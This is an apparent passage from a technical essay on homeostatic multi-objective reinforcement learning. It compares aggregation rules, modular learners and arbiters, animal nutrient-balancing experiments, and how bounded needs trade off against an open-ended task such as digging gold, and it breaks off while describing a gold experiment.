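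The limit applies to a total, so a budget of 10 permits either ten steps at 1 unit beyond the tolerance or one step at 10 units, which would be fatal in the enclosure. The penalty weight also starts low and rises only after violations, and an agent learning in a single life may not survive those violations. Constraints have no ranking, so if the water and food limits cannot both be met, both weights rise without end and the method does not determine which need should take priority.

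Ranked thresholds determine which needs take priority when the agent cannot satisfy them all. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the ranking has no effect when the agent can satisfy every constraint at once. A designer can therefore imitate ranked thresholds by solving a series of constrained problems, starting with only the most important constraint and adding the next one each time until the problem becomes impossible. With K objectives, this takes up to K training runs, or fewer with a binary search.

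### Should basic needs have strict priority?

Strict priority is appealing for safety. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a car changing lanes, which should avoid collisions first, keep to its lane second and regulate its speed third. Under a weighted sum, enough saved time would justify a collision. Hayes and colleagues write that many people may find it unacceptable to combine moral factors and economic outcomes into one number. Ranking objectives is also easier than weighting them when they have no common unit, as with money, time and carbon emissions.

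Pihlakas thinks that designers probably neither want nor need lexicographic ordering for homeostatic objectives. He accepts that these objectives resemble constraints, because an agent cannot satisfy most of them ahead of time and has to meet them reasonably well at every moment. But steep penalties already give a badly neglected need most of the influence, without a jump at any level. Smith and colleagues add that a designer may not know the right threshold beforehand, and that a priority that fades gradually may be closer to what people want than one that disappears at a threshold.

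Much of the disagreement depends on what the threshold represents. The tolerance of a water store is set by convention, and a deviation of 1.1 does the body little more harm than one of 0.9. That difference doesn't justify an unlimited exchange rate at the threshold, which starves the agent in the enclosure. A fatal limit is different because no amount of warmth compensates for death. A rule that put survival ahead of comfort would have sent the agent to the food.

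Even at fatal limits, there is no good reason to rank the needs against one another, because dying of thirst is no worse than dying of hunger. It is better to combine them into one objective, the probability of staying alive, and rank that above the other objectives. Strict priority would then make the agent give up any amount of comfort to reduce its risk of death by one in a billion. A threshold on the risk prevents this, but the agent then faces the same learning problems as the space trader, whose 88% was the same type of threshold.

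## Giving each need its own learner

A thresholded agent already keeps a separate estimate for each objective. Modular reinforcement learning goes further by giving each need its own learner and reward, such as the fall in that need's drive. At every step, each learner scores the available actions, and an arbiter uses the scores to choose one. The designer does not define a combined drive, so the needs trade off against one another only when the arbiter compares their scores.

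The usual reason for giving each need its own learner is to make the learning problem smaller. According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, the computational burden of ordinary reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the enclosure with food, water and a lamp, a single learner faces more than a million combinations of position and store levels, even when temperature is left out. A food learner that observes only its position and food store faces fewer than 15,000, as does a water learner that observes only its position and water store.

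### One decision under two arbiters

Suppose the agent stands at the north wall, halfway between the food and the water, with the lamp in the south-east corner. Each learner scores an action by the discounted reward its own need would receive if every later action served that need. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still delays arrival by one step and cuts the score to 90% of the best one. A step in the wrong direction delays arrival by two steps and cuts it to 81%. The best scores in this invented example are 600 for food, 500 for water and 200 for temperature.

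| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Temperature learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 600 | 405 | 162 | 1167 |
| East | 486 | 500 | 200 | 1186 |
| South | 486 | 405 | 200 | 1091 |
| Stand still | 540 | 450 | 180 | 1170 |

If the arbiter adds the scores, the agent goes east, because that step brings it closer to both the water and the lamp. If the arbiter follows the highest single score, the agent goes west, because food's score of 600 is the highest. The forum post *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulated agent that uses the second rule. At each step, it considers ten random movements and makes the one with the highest score from any single subagent.

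A learner can win such a contest just because all its scores are high, even if they barely differ between actions. W-learning, which Mark Humphrys developed in the 1990s, avoids this by comparing how much each learner would lose if the agent didn't take that learner's preferred action. Simpkins and Isbell write in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that, on problems like the one they studied, a negotiated version of W-learning does worse than adding the learners' scores.

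### The rule behind each arbiter

Adding the learners' scores amounts to adding their separate drives, provided the scores reflect what the agent will do. If each learner uses Keramati and Gutkin's drive for its own variable, the arbiter in effect adds deviations raised to the power n/m. The root is no longer taken over a sum of several needs, so cross-inhibition disappears.

Following the learner with the highest score is closer to the worst-variable rule, since lower scores cannot add up to override the highest. But a score measures what an action can gain, not how far a variable is off target. Suppose water is 3 tolerances short and ten steps away, food is 2 short and within reach, and one visit restores either completely. With squared drives, water scores 9 × 0.35 = 3.1 after discounting for the delay and food scores 4, so the agent eats first. With fourth powers the scores are 28 and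 16, so it goes to the water first.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) transforms each subtask's rewards and scores so that adding them up respects the designer's fixed order of importance.

### One network against four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs directly. They used a grid with four resources, one at each corner of a square ten steps wide. The amount of each resource falls off in a bell curve, to about 1% of its peak three steps away. The agent sees the resource levels in the three-by-three block around itself and starts in the middle of the square, where those levels are close to zero.

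The agent has four internal levels, one for each resource, which start at 0.5 and have a set point of 5. Each level drops by 0.004 a step and rises with the amount of its resource on the tile the agent enters. A run is one episode of 30,000 steps, so the agent has to learn while its levels fall. A forty-step tour of the corners lowers each level by only 0.16, about 3% of the set point, whereas the same tour in the enclosure uses up two thirds of the set point. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether an agent can find its resources and stop at the right level, and puts little pressure on it to choose between urgent needs.

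The single-learner agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, with drive reduction as its reward (n = 4 and m = 2). The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same observations, including all four internal levels, but its reward depended on only one of those levels. The arbiter added the networks' value estimates for each action. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the single network best.

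The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Both agents began by acting at random and cut the share of random actions to 1% over a period that the researchers varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network improved as this period grew, but the modular agent with a one-step period did at least as well as the best single networks.

The modular agent also learned faster. Averaged over 50 runs, its levels settled sooner, while the single network's overshot the set points. At step 15,000 the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had met before. The single network's other three levels were clearly disturbed and did not clearly recover, but the modular agent kept its own steady.

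The same four researchers followed this with a journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which reports that modular agents also coped with changing environments and kept regulating their needs well as the number of needs rose.

In the 2022 paper, Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that conflict between learners explains the exploration result. When the food learner wins and the agent walks to the food, the other three learners gain experience of places they would not have chosen. Once the food level is near its set point, the food learner's scores flatten and another need takes over. In the journal article's supporting analysis, they credit this exploration, together with more efficient representation, for the robustness to change and to larger numbers of needs.

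Separate learners may also be more stable, because the reward for a drink depends only on the water level, so changes in hunger don't invalidate what the water learner has learned. Dulberg and colleagues expected a further benefit from modules that attend to fewer features. Their experiment could show this only in part, because every network still received all four levels and had to learn to ignore three.

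### A second difference between the agents

The two agents also aggregated deviations differently. With n = 4 and m = 2, the single network's drive is the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. Each module's drive is its own deviation squared, so the modular agent's combined drive is the sum of the squared deviations. The table shows the total reward for returning one variable to its set point from 1 unit away.

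| State of the other three variables | Single network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| All on target | 1 | 1 |
| All 1 unit off | 0.27 | 1 |
| Two on target, one stuck at 20 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the perturbation test (last row), one variable is stuck 15 units from its set point, and the root shrinks the single network's reward for the other three almost to nothing. With a sum of squares, the network would have kept its full reward for those three, because the stuck variable adds a constant that cancels out. So the disturbance may come from cross-inhibition rather than from having one learner.

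The square root could also explain some of the single network's trouble with many needs. If N variables are equally far from their set points, the single network's reward for a small improvement in one of them is 1/√N of what a module would get, or a quarter with 16 needs. The 2022 experiment cannot separate the effects of the square root from those of modularity. Separating them would require a single network trained in the same world with the sum of squares as its drive.

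Evidence from other tasks suggests that splitting the problem speeds up learning. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 1,000 examples from a fruit-collecting task in which no fruit had a set point. The networks learned separate values for each fruit faster than the value of the whole task, although a perfect learner would have done better with the whole.

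### Every learner assumes it is in charge

The scores in the enclosure example are mistaken because each assumes that all later actions will serve one need, and the three assumptions cannot all be true. Suppose the lamp is in the middle of the south wall, directly opposite the agent, and each learner's best score is 500. A step west, east or south then approaches one resource and moves away from the other two, for a sum of 500 + 405 + 405 = 1310. Standing still delays all three by one step, for a higher sum of 3 × 450 = 1350.

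The agent stands still. At the next step the scores have the same pattern, so it stands still again, and it dies with food and water five steps away on either side. Standing still is not the best action for any learner, and it actually earns nothing. Visiting the food, then the water, then the lamp would have been worth about 735 on the same scale, not counting the time spent at each.

Laroche and colleagues trace the error to the order of two operations. Each learner assumes its own best next action, and the arbiter adds the results, but the agent can take only one action:

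sum of each need's best score ≥ best summed score of any one action

In the example, the left side is 1500 and the right side is 1350. They call a state where this gap outweighs the benefit of moving an attractor, and compare the result to the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies undecided. The donkey's problem depends on a tie, but an attractor does not, so random tie-breaking does not help. In the example, the agent moves only if one need accounts for more than γ/(1 + γ) of the total, or 47%. The agent can therefore start moving again if one need worsens faster than the others, but not if they all worsen together. An arbiter that follows the learner with the highest score escapes at once, because one step towards any resource raises that learner's score and lowers the others.

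Attractors also appeared in their main test, a maze game with two roaming ghosts. The maze had 75 possible fruit positions, with one learner for each. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), which is one third for four moves.

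Dulberg and colleagues trained their modules by standard deep Q-learning, which makes the same assumption of control, yet their agent did not get stuck. The layout probably helped, because with resources at the four corners of a square, some step always brings the agent closer to at least half of what it needs. Their discount factor of 0.5 also helped, but it reduces a reward ten steps away to 0.1% of its value, which would be a serious handicap in the enclosure.

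The remedy is for each learner to predict what the agent will actually do. In Sarsa, a learner updates its scores using the action the agent takes next, whichever need that action serves. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that adding the scores of Sarsa learners leads to the globally optimal policy, while adding those of independent Q-learners does not. In the maze game, a similar method from Laroche and colleagues was nearly optimal with a discount factor of 0.9. With noisy rewards, it beat the short-sighted learners even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance of the noise in theirs.

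This remedy loses some of the advantages of separate learners. The agent's next action depends on every need, so a learner can predict it reliably only by observing the whole state, which brings back the full set of more than a million combinations. The water learner's scores also depend on hunger again, because a hungry agent spends less time at the water.

### Scales and learned arbiters

Adding learners' scores requires their rewards to be on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell tested this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, with a separate learner for each goal. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written it, the performance of the rabbit that added scores settled at a lower level.

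No arbiter can avoid such problems entirely. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 proof by Bhat and colleagues that applies Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to learners that vote on actions. With three or more actions, no arbiter can at once handle every set of learners, follow unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options, be unaffected by the scale of any learner's scores and prevent any one learner from always winning. A homeostatic agent's arbiter can be sensitive to scale if the designer measures all deviations in tolerance units, but errors in the tolerances then affect the arbitration.

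*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the need to choose an arbitration function as a disadvantage of the whole approach. Simpkins and Isbell have the agent learn this function instead. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, is another learner that picks which module controls the next action, and it performed as well after the change of scale as before. It learns only from how well each module's advice turned out, not from the modules' scores, so it cannot choose a compromise that no module ranks first.

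Arbi-Q also needs its own reward that expresses the agent's overall goal. For the rabbit, Simpkins and Isbell used 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. For an agent with set points, the obvious choice is the fall in a combined drive, so the designer still has to pick an aggregation rule.

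## When the needs cannot all be met

Hunger and thirst conflict in the enclosure because the food and water are ten steps apart, but the agent can eat now and drink later. Scheduling cannot resolve other conflicts. If the lamp fails, the agent cannot stay warm under any schedule, and the aggregation rule determines how much food and water it gives up trying.

### How long to stay at one source

Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, calls the first kind of conflict a matter of time granularity, meaning how long an agent may treat its needs unequally before it has to switch. Suppose the agent ignores the lamp and starts at the food with both stores at 30, half their set point. It then makes regular rounds, spending the same number of steps at each source:

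| Steps per visit | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per round | 26 | 34 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Share of the round spent walking | 77% | 59% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Change in each store per round | −11 | +1 | +10 | +25 | +40 |
| Water left on first reaching the spring | 17 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

With three-step visits, the agent spends three quarters of its time walking, and its stores drain faster than it refills them. Twenty-step visits would refill the stores fastest, but the agent would reach the spring with an empty water store. Between these extremes, each extra step at the food speeds up the recovery but lets the water fall further.

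Once both stores are back near 60, shorter visits are better. A round breaks even when the food eaten in it covers the steps it takes. With k steps at each source and T steps between them, that means

5k = 2k + 2T, so k = 2T/3

For sources ten steps apart, k is 6.7, so seven steps is the shortest visit that works. An agent that stays longer has to rest during each round to avoid overfilling, and each extra step of the visit widens the swing in its stores by about four units. The mean squared deviation of each store, in tolerance units, is about 0.65 with seven-step visits, 1.3 with ten and 5.3 with twenty.

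The best visit length grows in proportion to the distance between the sources. When the sources are 45 steps apart, the shortest workable visit is 30 steps, and each store swings between 0 and 120. If they are any further apart, the agent can survive only by filling its stores to more than twice the set point.

A rule based only on the present moment cannot account for this. An agent that always heads for the source that reduces its larger deviation leaves each source after a step or two, and it dies within about a hundred steps even if it starts with full stores. A simple fix is to have it switch only when the other deviation is larger by some margin. Each step at a source changes the gap between the two stores by five units, while walking leaves the gap unchanged, so a margin of M units produces visits of 2M/5 steps. Seven-step visits need a margin of 17.5 units, or 1.75 tolerances.

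An agent that plans ahead needs no margin, because the future drives it predicts already reflect the long walk. Pihlakas says the agent needs some strategic thinking to choose the granularity.

### How animals switch

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues studied the same problem in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (2015). Their simulated animal moves between food and water some distance apart, always heading for the one it is more motivated to seek. Each motivation follows its deficit with a lag and can suppress the other motivation. A random interruption ends the run, and the score is the sum of the two squared deficits at that moment.

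If switching carries no penalty, the best strategy is always to serve the larger deficit. When switching requires travel, the best settings in every condition that Marshall and colleagues tried included cross-inhibition stronger than the rate at which motivation decays. One motivation then stays high and the other low, so the animal switches less often. Settings in this region scored within 3% of the best found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged more than 12%.

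This kind of cross-inhibition makes the animal stick with what it is doing, much like the margin in the enclosure, whereas the kind in Keramati and Gutkin's drive lowers a reward. The model probably understates the danger of sticking with one activity too long, because a need's deficit does not grow while the animal attends to another need.

In experiments that Marshall and colleagues cite, animals made longer visits and switched less often when researchers moved the sources of different nutrients further apart, as the enclosure's formula predicts. The marginal value theorem in ecology gives a similar result for food patches that run out. An animal should leave a patch when its intake there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time, so longer journeys justify longer stays. In the enclosure the sources never run out, and staying becomes less worthwhile because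 of the set point instead.

There are reasons to persist besides travel. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) offered mice that were both hungry and thirsty hundreds of choices between food and water from two equally accessible spouts. The mice did not fill up on one before turning to the other, as a priority order would suggest, or serve the larger need until the two were equal and then alternate, as an agent following its worst variable might.

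The mice made the same choice many times in a row, then switched suddenly. When the two needs were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these runs fit a process with a 6% chance of stopping after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did.

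Switching spouts took these mice almost no time or effort, so travel time within the experiment cannot explain their persistence. Persistence may be a general habit that is useful in the wild, where food and water are often far apart. Either way, the bouts show that an animal's momentary choices are poor evidence about its aggregation rule, since a mouse that cares equally about both needs may still choose food fifteen times in a row.

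Some needs also have to be met in a particular order. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a test in which an agent eats beans to maintain its satiety and hydration. A salty bean has an immediate benefit but lowers hydration after a fixed delay. To eat one safely, the agent has to find a hydration bean first, keep it while eating the salty one, and eat it once the loss arrives. The agent can serve other needs in the meantime, so it has to remember an unfinished plan as well as its current deviations.

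### A need that hardly responds

Now suppose the lamp has almost burnt out. The agent has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings, 5 tolerances below its set point, and will get no colder. One unit of effort reduces its food or water deviation by 1 tolerance but its temperature deviation by only 0.01. Reducing the temperature deviation by 0.1 tolerances therefore takes as much effort as reducing the food deviation by 10.

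If the agent adds deviations raised to the power n, a little effort on food at deviation x lowers the sum by n·xⁿ⁻¹ per unit. The same effort under the lamp lowers it by 0.01 · n · 5ⁿ⁻¹. The agent therefore serves food and water until they reach the level where the two are equal,

x = 5 · 0.01^(1/(n−1))

and puts any further effort into the lamp. The next table gives this level for each rule, with thresholds of 1 for the priority orders.

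| Aggregation rule | Deviation at which food and water lose out to the lamp |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute deviations | 0 |
| Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 0.05 |
| Sum of exponentials | 0.4 |
| Sum of cubes | 0.5 |
| Priority order, temperature last | 1 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1.1 |
| Sum of eighth powers | 2.6 |
| Worst-variable rule or leximin | 5 |
| Priority order, temperature first | No limit |

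With a sum of squares, the agent meets its needs for food and water and spends only its remaining effort on warming itself at the lamp. Separate learners with squared drives do the same, whether the arbiter adds their scores or follows the highest one, because the scores measure what an action can achieve. With the worst-variable rule, effort spent on food earns no reward until food is as far from its target as temperature is, so the agent ends up cold, hungry and thirsty.

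This result is separate from the sacrifice limit, which does not account for what effort can achieve. High powers keep that limit low, but the same property is a disadvantage when the needs cannot all be met, because protecting the worst need then means lowering the others to its level.

A priority order can give the best or the worst outcome, depending on where the designer ranks temperature. If temperature comes first, it never reaches its threshold, so the agent never considers food or water and stays under the lamp until it starves. A small slack would prevent this. If the agent treats all actions within 0.1 tolerances of the best as equal for temperature, the lamp's 0.01 advantage no longer matters and the agent can go and eat.

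The agent's behavior under leximin and the priority order also changes abruptly if the lamp fails completely. No action then affects temperature, so all actions tie on it and the agent goes on to its other needs, whereas a lamp that still gave a trace of heat would ruin the agent. Learned estimates rarely tie, however, so a learning agent may in practice behave as though the dead lamp still worked.

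### Letting a need go

Pihlakas argues that some homeostatic objectives may be impossible to achieve without sacrificing everything else, and that the agent then needs some form of triage. Otherwise, such an objective becomes "sort of a negative utility monster", and the agent attends only to it because it always stays furthest from its target. He lists this as an open challenge and does not specify a triage procedure.

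The worked case suggests that the problem depends more on the aggregation rule than his description implies. An agent that picks the need with the largest deviation does face the monster problem. An agent that minimizes a sum of squares compares what its effort would achieve for each need, so it largely ignores the lamp without an explicit instruction to do so.

With steeper penalties, the stuck need again dominates the others as it gets worse. Under exponential penalties, the agent holds the food and water deviations at the stuck deviation minus ln 100 (about 4.6). If temperature is stuck at 5, they stay at 0.4, but if it is stuck at 10, they rise to 5.4, close to the fatal deviation of 6 in the earlier example. Under squared penalties, they would rise only to 0.1.

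Even the sum-of-squares agent spends all its spare effort under the lamp, but a penalty on effort can stop it. At a deviation of 5, a unit of effort there lowers the sum of squares by 0.1, so a penalty of 0.5 per unit is enough. The same penalty would not stop an agent that sums exponentials, for which a unit of effort lowers the total by 1.5, or fourth powers, for which it lowers the total by 5.

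A designer who wants steep penalties could cap them instead. If the penalty stops growing at 4 tolerances, the stuck temperature adds a constant to the drive, and the lamp offers no reward. A water deficit of 5 tolerances still matters to an agent that plans ahead, because drinking will bring the deficit below the cap and lower the drive. But the agent no longer distinguishes a deviation of 4 from one of 5.9, so the designer needs to add a separate penalty for dying. The cap also fails if the agent can't foresee that a few more drinks would bring the deficit below 4.

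None of this helps if the need goes unmet only because the designer entered an impossible set point. The agent would then be better off ignoring the deviation, but the right fix is to correct the set point.

An agent that divides its effort between two needs may meet neither, as in the saying Pihlakas quotes, that whoever pursues two rabbits catches neither. Suppose food and water are ten steps away in opposite directions, both are about to run out for good, and the agent can reach only one. If it commits to one, its final deviations are 0 and 5, and if it wavers, they are 5 and 5. Committing scores better under a sum of squares (25 against 50) and under leximin, while the plain worst-variable rule scores both outcomes at 5. An agent that chose again at random at every step could also end up with neither, so persistence like that of the mice is useful here.

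### Animals on unbalanced food

Some nutrition experiments deliberately give animals food that cannot meet all their needs. In Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer's geometric framework, each nutrient is one axis of a space, and the amounts an animal needs form a point in that space. *Integrative models of nutrient balancing* calls this point the intake target. An animal with a choice of foods can mix them to reach the target. An animal with a single unbalanced food can only decide how much of it to eat, so it will get too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. Biologists call the pattern of these decisions across different foods a rule of compromise.

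For example, suppose the target is 60 units each of protein and carbohydrate, and the only food has three units of carbohydrate for every unit of protein. The aggregation rules predict these intakes:

| Rule of compromise | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten | Matching aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the carbohydrate target | 20 | 60 | Sum of absolute deviations |
| Closest distance | 24 | 72 | Sum of squares |
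| Equal distance | 30 | 90 | Worst-variable rule |
| No interaction | 60 | 180 | Priority order, protein first |

The closest-distance rule minimizes the straight-line distance to the target. The equal-distance rule makes the surplus of one nutrient equal to the shortage of the other, which minimizes the larger of the two deviations. Under the no-interaction rule, the animal regulates one nutrient and accepts any amount of the other. Minimizing the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations gives intakes of 27.5 and 82.5, between those of the closest-distance and equal-distance rules.

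In *A comparison of nutritional regulation* (2002), Simpson, Raubenheimer and colleagues compared the solitary form of the desert locust, which lives at low densities, with the swarming form it turns into when crowded. They kept some young locusts of each form on one of five foods, ranging from 7% protein and 35% carbohydrate to 35% protein and 7% carbohydrate, and gave others a choice of two foods. When given a choice, both forms reached about the same target, so their set points did not differ.

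On single foods, the two forms did compromise differently. For the first eight days, the solitary locusts ate less as the food became more unbalanced, and their intakes followed the arc that the closest distance rule predicts. The swarming form ate more of the most unbalanced foods, and its intakes lay closer to a straight line. The paper describes closest distance as minimizing the absolute sum of the two errors, but that would make the animals stop as soon as they reached the target for the more plentiful nutrient. Minimizing the sum of the squared errors fits the arc better.

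Simpson and colleagues attribute the difference to what each form can expect to eat next. Swarming locusts travel and come across many plants, so a surplus of carbohydrate today can balance a surplus of protein tomorrow. Solitary locusts move little and live among few plant species, so they are more likely to be stuck with an imbalance. On this account, only the swarming form behaves as if it can meet its needs in turn.

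The differences in survival and fat gain fit this account. No solitary locust died in the experiment, while the swarming form survived less well on the food with the least protein, where it had overeaten most. Swarming survivors on that food had gained 102 mg of fat, compared with 72 mg for the solitary form. The migratory locust is harder to explain because it also swarms but follows closest distance. Simpson and colleagues suggest that it encounters less variety in its food because it eats only grasses, though nobody had measured this.

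*Nutrigonometry IV* (Morimoto, 2023) introduces a test of the closest distance rule. At the closest point, the line to the target forms a right angle with the line of intakes the food allows. A smaller angle means that the animal ate past that point. The closest distance rule predicts 90° for every food, while the equal distance rule predicts a specific angle for each food, so the measured angles can be compared with both.

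| Protein to carbohydrate | Equal distance predicts | Migratory locust | Desert locust | *Spodoptera littoralis* (moth) | *Spodoptera exempta* (moth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | −34° | +3° | −24° | −23° | −42° |
| 1:2 | −18° | +6° | −18° | −10° | −36° |
| 1:1 | 0° | +8° | +7° | −2° | 0° |
| 2:1 | −18° | +1° | −23° | −13° | −6° |
| 5:1 | −34° | −10° | −31° | −30° | −8° |

The migratory locust, a specialist, roughly follows the closest-distance rule. The desert locust and *S. littoralis*, both generalists, are nearer to the equal-distance rule. *S. exempta*, another specialist, follows the closest-distance rule on protein-rich foods but eats far more than it predicts on carbohydrate-rich ones, as if a shortage of protein mattered more than a surplus of carbohydrate. A sum of squares that weights protein more heavily would produce a similar bias.

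The table is rough evidence. Morimoto read the locust averages off a published graph and simulated the variation around them, and the uncertainty for the moths is often 10° to 20° in either direction. Fruit flies also don't fit the pattern. They are generalists, yet they followed the closest-distance rule on most foods and ate even less than it predicts on the foods richest in carbohydrate.

*Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche*, a study of pharaoh ants, also links the equal distance rule to generalists, which can make up an imbalance later. Squared costs seem to be common across insects, birds and mammals. According to *Geometry of compensatory feeding*, Cheng, Simpson and Raubenheimer (2008) found in *A geometry of regulatory scaling* that the cost of a deviation often grows with its square and that animals tend to minimize the Euclidean distance to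 the target. Penalties can also differ above and below the target. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition* cites a ground beetle whose egg production responds asymmetrically to protein and fat, which would call for separate tolerances for excess and deficit.

An animal's compromise alone does not reveal its aggregation rule, because metabolism also affects what it eats. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot, which learned from a sum-of-squares objective and then had to live on food with a fixed mixture of two nutrients. The robot's intakes followed the closest distance rule. When they raised the weight on one nutrient in steps, up to 16 times the weight on the other, its intakes moved towards the no-interaction rule.

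The same sum of squares produced equal distance only after the robot's body was changed so that a surplus of one nutrient could replace a shortage of the other. With one-for-one replacement, only the total of the two nutrients matters, and keeping that total constant produces equal distance. The desert locust may therefore be minimizing the sum of squares with a flexible metabolism instead of following its worst variable. This can explain only part of its behaviour, because the locusts also overate on carbohydrate-rich foods. Animals can burn surplus protein for energy, but they can't make protein from carbohydrate alone.

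People seem to come closer to following a priority order. Simpson and Raubenheimer argue in *The geometry of human nutrition* that the appetite for protein drives people on a modern Western diet to eat too many calories. In the worked example, someone who insisted on getting 60 units of protein from that food would also eat 180 units of carbohydrate, three times the target. Pihlakas warns of the same risk in artificial agents, since pursuing a higher-priority objective can cause extreme losses in a lower one. He suggests giving top rank to every objective for which an extreme loss would be unacceptable.

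## Combining bounded needs with an open-ended task

Designers usually want an agent to do some work as well as keep its food, water and temperature on target, and work seldom has a set point. Suppose they put gold in the empty south-west corner of the enclosure and want the agent to dig up as much as it can. Gold is then an open-ended objective, because more is always better.

A need contributes at most zero to the agent's total reward, when its variable is at the set point, while the reward for gold has no upper limit. With squared deviations, an empty water store is 6 tolerances from its set point and gives a penalty of 36 points per step. If each unit of gold adds one point, 37 extra units per step more than offset that penalty. A larger penalty only increases the amount of gold needed to offset it.

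### How far the agent drifts for its work

A model with one need shows how much the agent gives up. Let x be the distance, in tolerances, that the agent lets its water drift from the set point, and suppose each tolerance of drift leaves it time to produce c more units of output per step. With a squared penalty on the drift and one point per unit of output, the agent's total per step is

cx − x²

More drift pays until the next small amount costs as much as it brings in. That happens when c equals 2x, so the agent chooses

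x = c/2

The drift is 0.5 tolerances when c is 1, 6 when c is 12, and 8 when c is 16. A deviation of 6 was fatal in the earlier examples. Keramati and Gutkin's overeating animal is a special case in which eating is the work, and the animal's effective set point shifts by half the bonus per unit of food.

The value of c also depends on the unit of output. Counting gold in grams instead of troy ounces makes c about 31 times larger, and the agent then drifts 31 times as far in the same enclosure. Learning to dig faster also increases c, because the agent then produces more for each tolerance of drift. A weight that was safe early in training may therefore be unsafe later.

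Steeper penalties slow the drift without stopping it:

| Penalty on drift x | Drift at c = 1 | Drift at c = 4 | Drift at c = 16 | Value of c at which drift reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| x⁴ | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6 | 864 |
| exp(x) − 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 403 |

If the penalty is the plain deviation, the agent does not drift when c is below 1 and drifts without limit when c is above 1. The same is true of a worst-variable rule when the drifting need is the worst one.

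Taking a root over several needs makes the agent let one need drift further when another is already off target. With the square root of summed fourth powers, the penalty for a single need drifting by x is x², and the drift at c = 1 is 0.5 tolerances. If food is also stuck 5 tolerances off target, cross-inhibition raises the drift in water to 2.3 tolerances.

### Letting extra output count for less

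Besides penalizing drift, a designer can apply a concave function to the output, so that each additional unit adds less than the one before. The next table compares three ways of counting output, all with the same squared penalty.

| Value of output cx | Drift at c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 16 | c = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: cx | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + cx) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
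| Exponential: 1 − exp(−cx) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

With the logarithm, the agent's best drift is

x = (√(1 + 2c²) − 1) / 2c

which rises with c but never passes √½, or about 0.71 tolerances. The agent still produces more as its work becomes more productive, with 10.8 units of output at c = 16 compared with 0.37 at c = 1. It does so almost entirely by using the same drift to better effect.

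With the exponential function, the drift rises to a peak of 0.43 when c is about 2.3 and then falls. A higher c yields more output per tolerance of drift, but the extra output makes each further unit less valuable. The second effect outweighs the first once output exceeds 1 unit. With the logarithm it never does, so the drift keeps rising slowly towards its limit.

That limit depends on how much weight the designer gives the task. If the logarithm has a weight of w, the drift stays below

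√(w/2)

A designer can therefore set w to 2 to limit drift to one tolerance, or to 0.5 to limit it to half a tolerance. The main practical advantage over a linear term is that the designer doesn't need to know c in advance.

### Rates, totals and drive reduction

The logarithm can apply to the output of each step or to the total so far, and the choice greatly changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose c is 16 and the agent works for 100 steps without discounting. If the logarithm applies to each step, the agent drifts by 0.68 tolerances throughout and produces about 1,080 units. If it applies to the total, the agent drifts by only 0.07 tolerances and produces about 113 units, because each extra unit adds very little to the logarithm of a large total. The agent then works less and less as the total grows, which suits a job with a natural end but not one that someone needs done every day.

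Drive reduction multiplies the weight of the needs by 1 − γ relative to any other reward, as with the robot's effort penalties. If γ is 0.99 and the designer simply adds a linear task reward, the agent in effect maximizes

cx − 0.01x²

At c = 1, it drifts by 50 tolerances instead of 0.5. Even the logarithm allows a drift of 6.6, which exceeds the fatal deviation, unless the designer multiplies the drive-reduction reward by 1/(1 − γ) (100 here).

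### The gold experiment

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas compared two concave rules, MORE and SFELLA, on a problem of this kind. MORE sums negative exponentials, while SFELLA switches to a logarithm for positive levels. They added a gold tile to the three-tile world with food at one end and drink at the other. A step on the gold tile adds 0.1 gold and reduces food by 0.018 and drink by 0.09. The agent's gold never drains away.

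The researchers first trained both agents as in the earlier test, then doubled the value of the gold tile four times, from 0.1 to 1.6, with 10 runs at each value.

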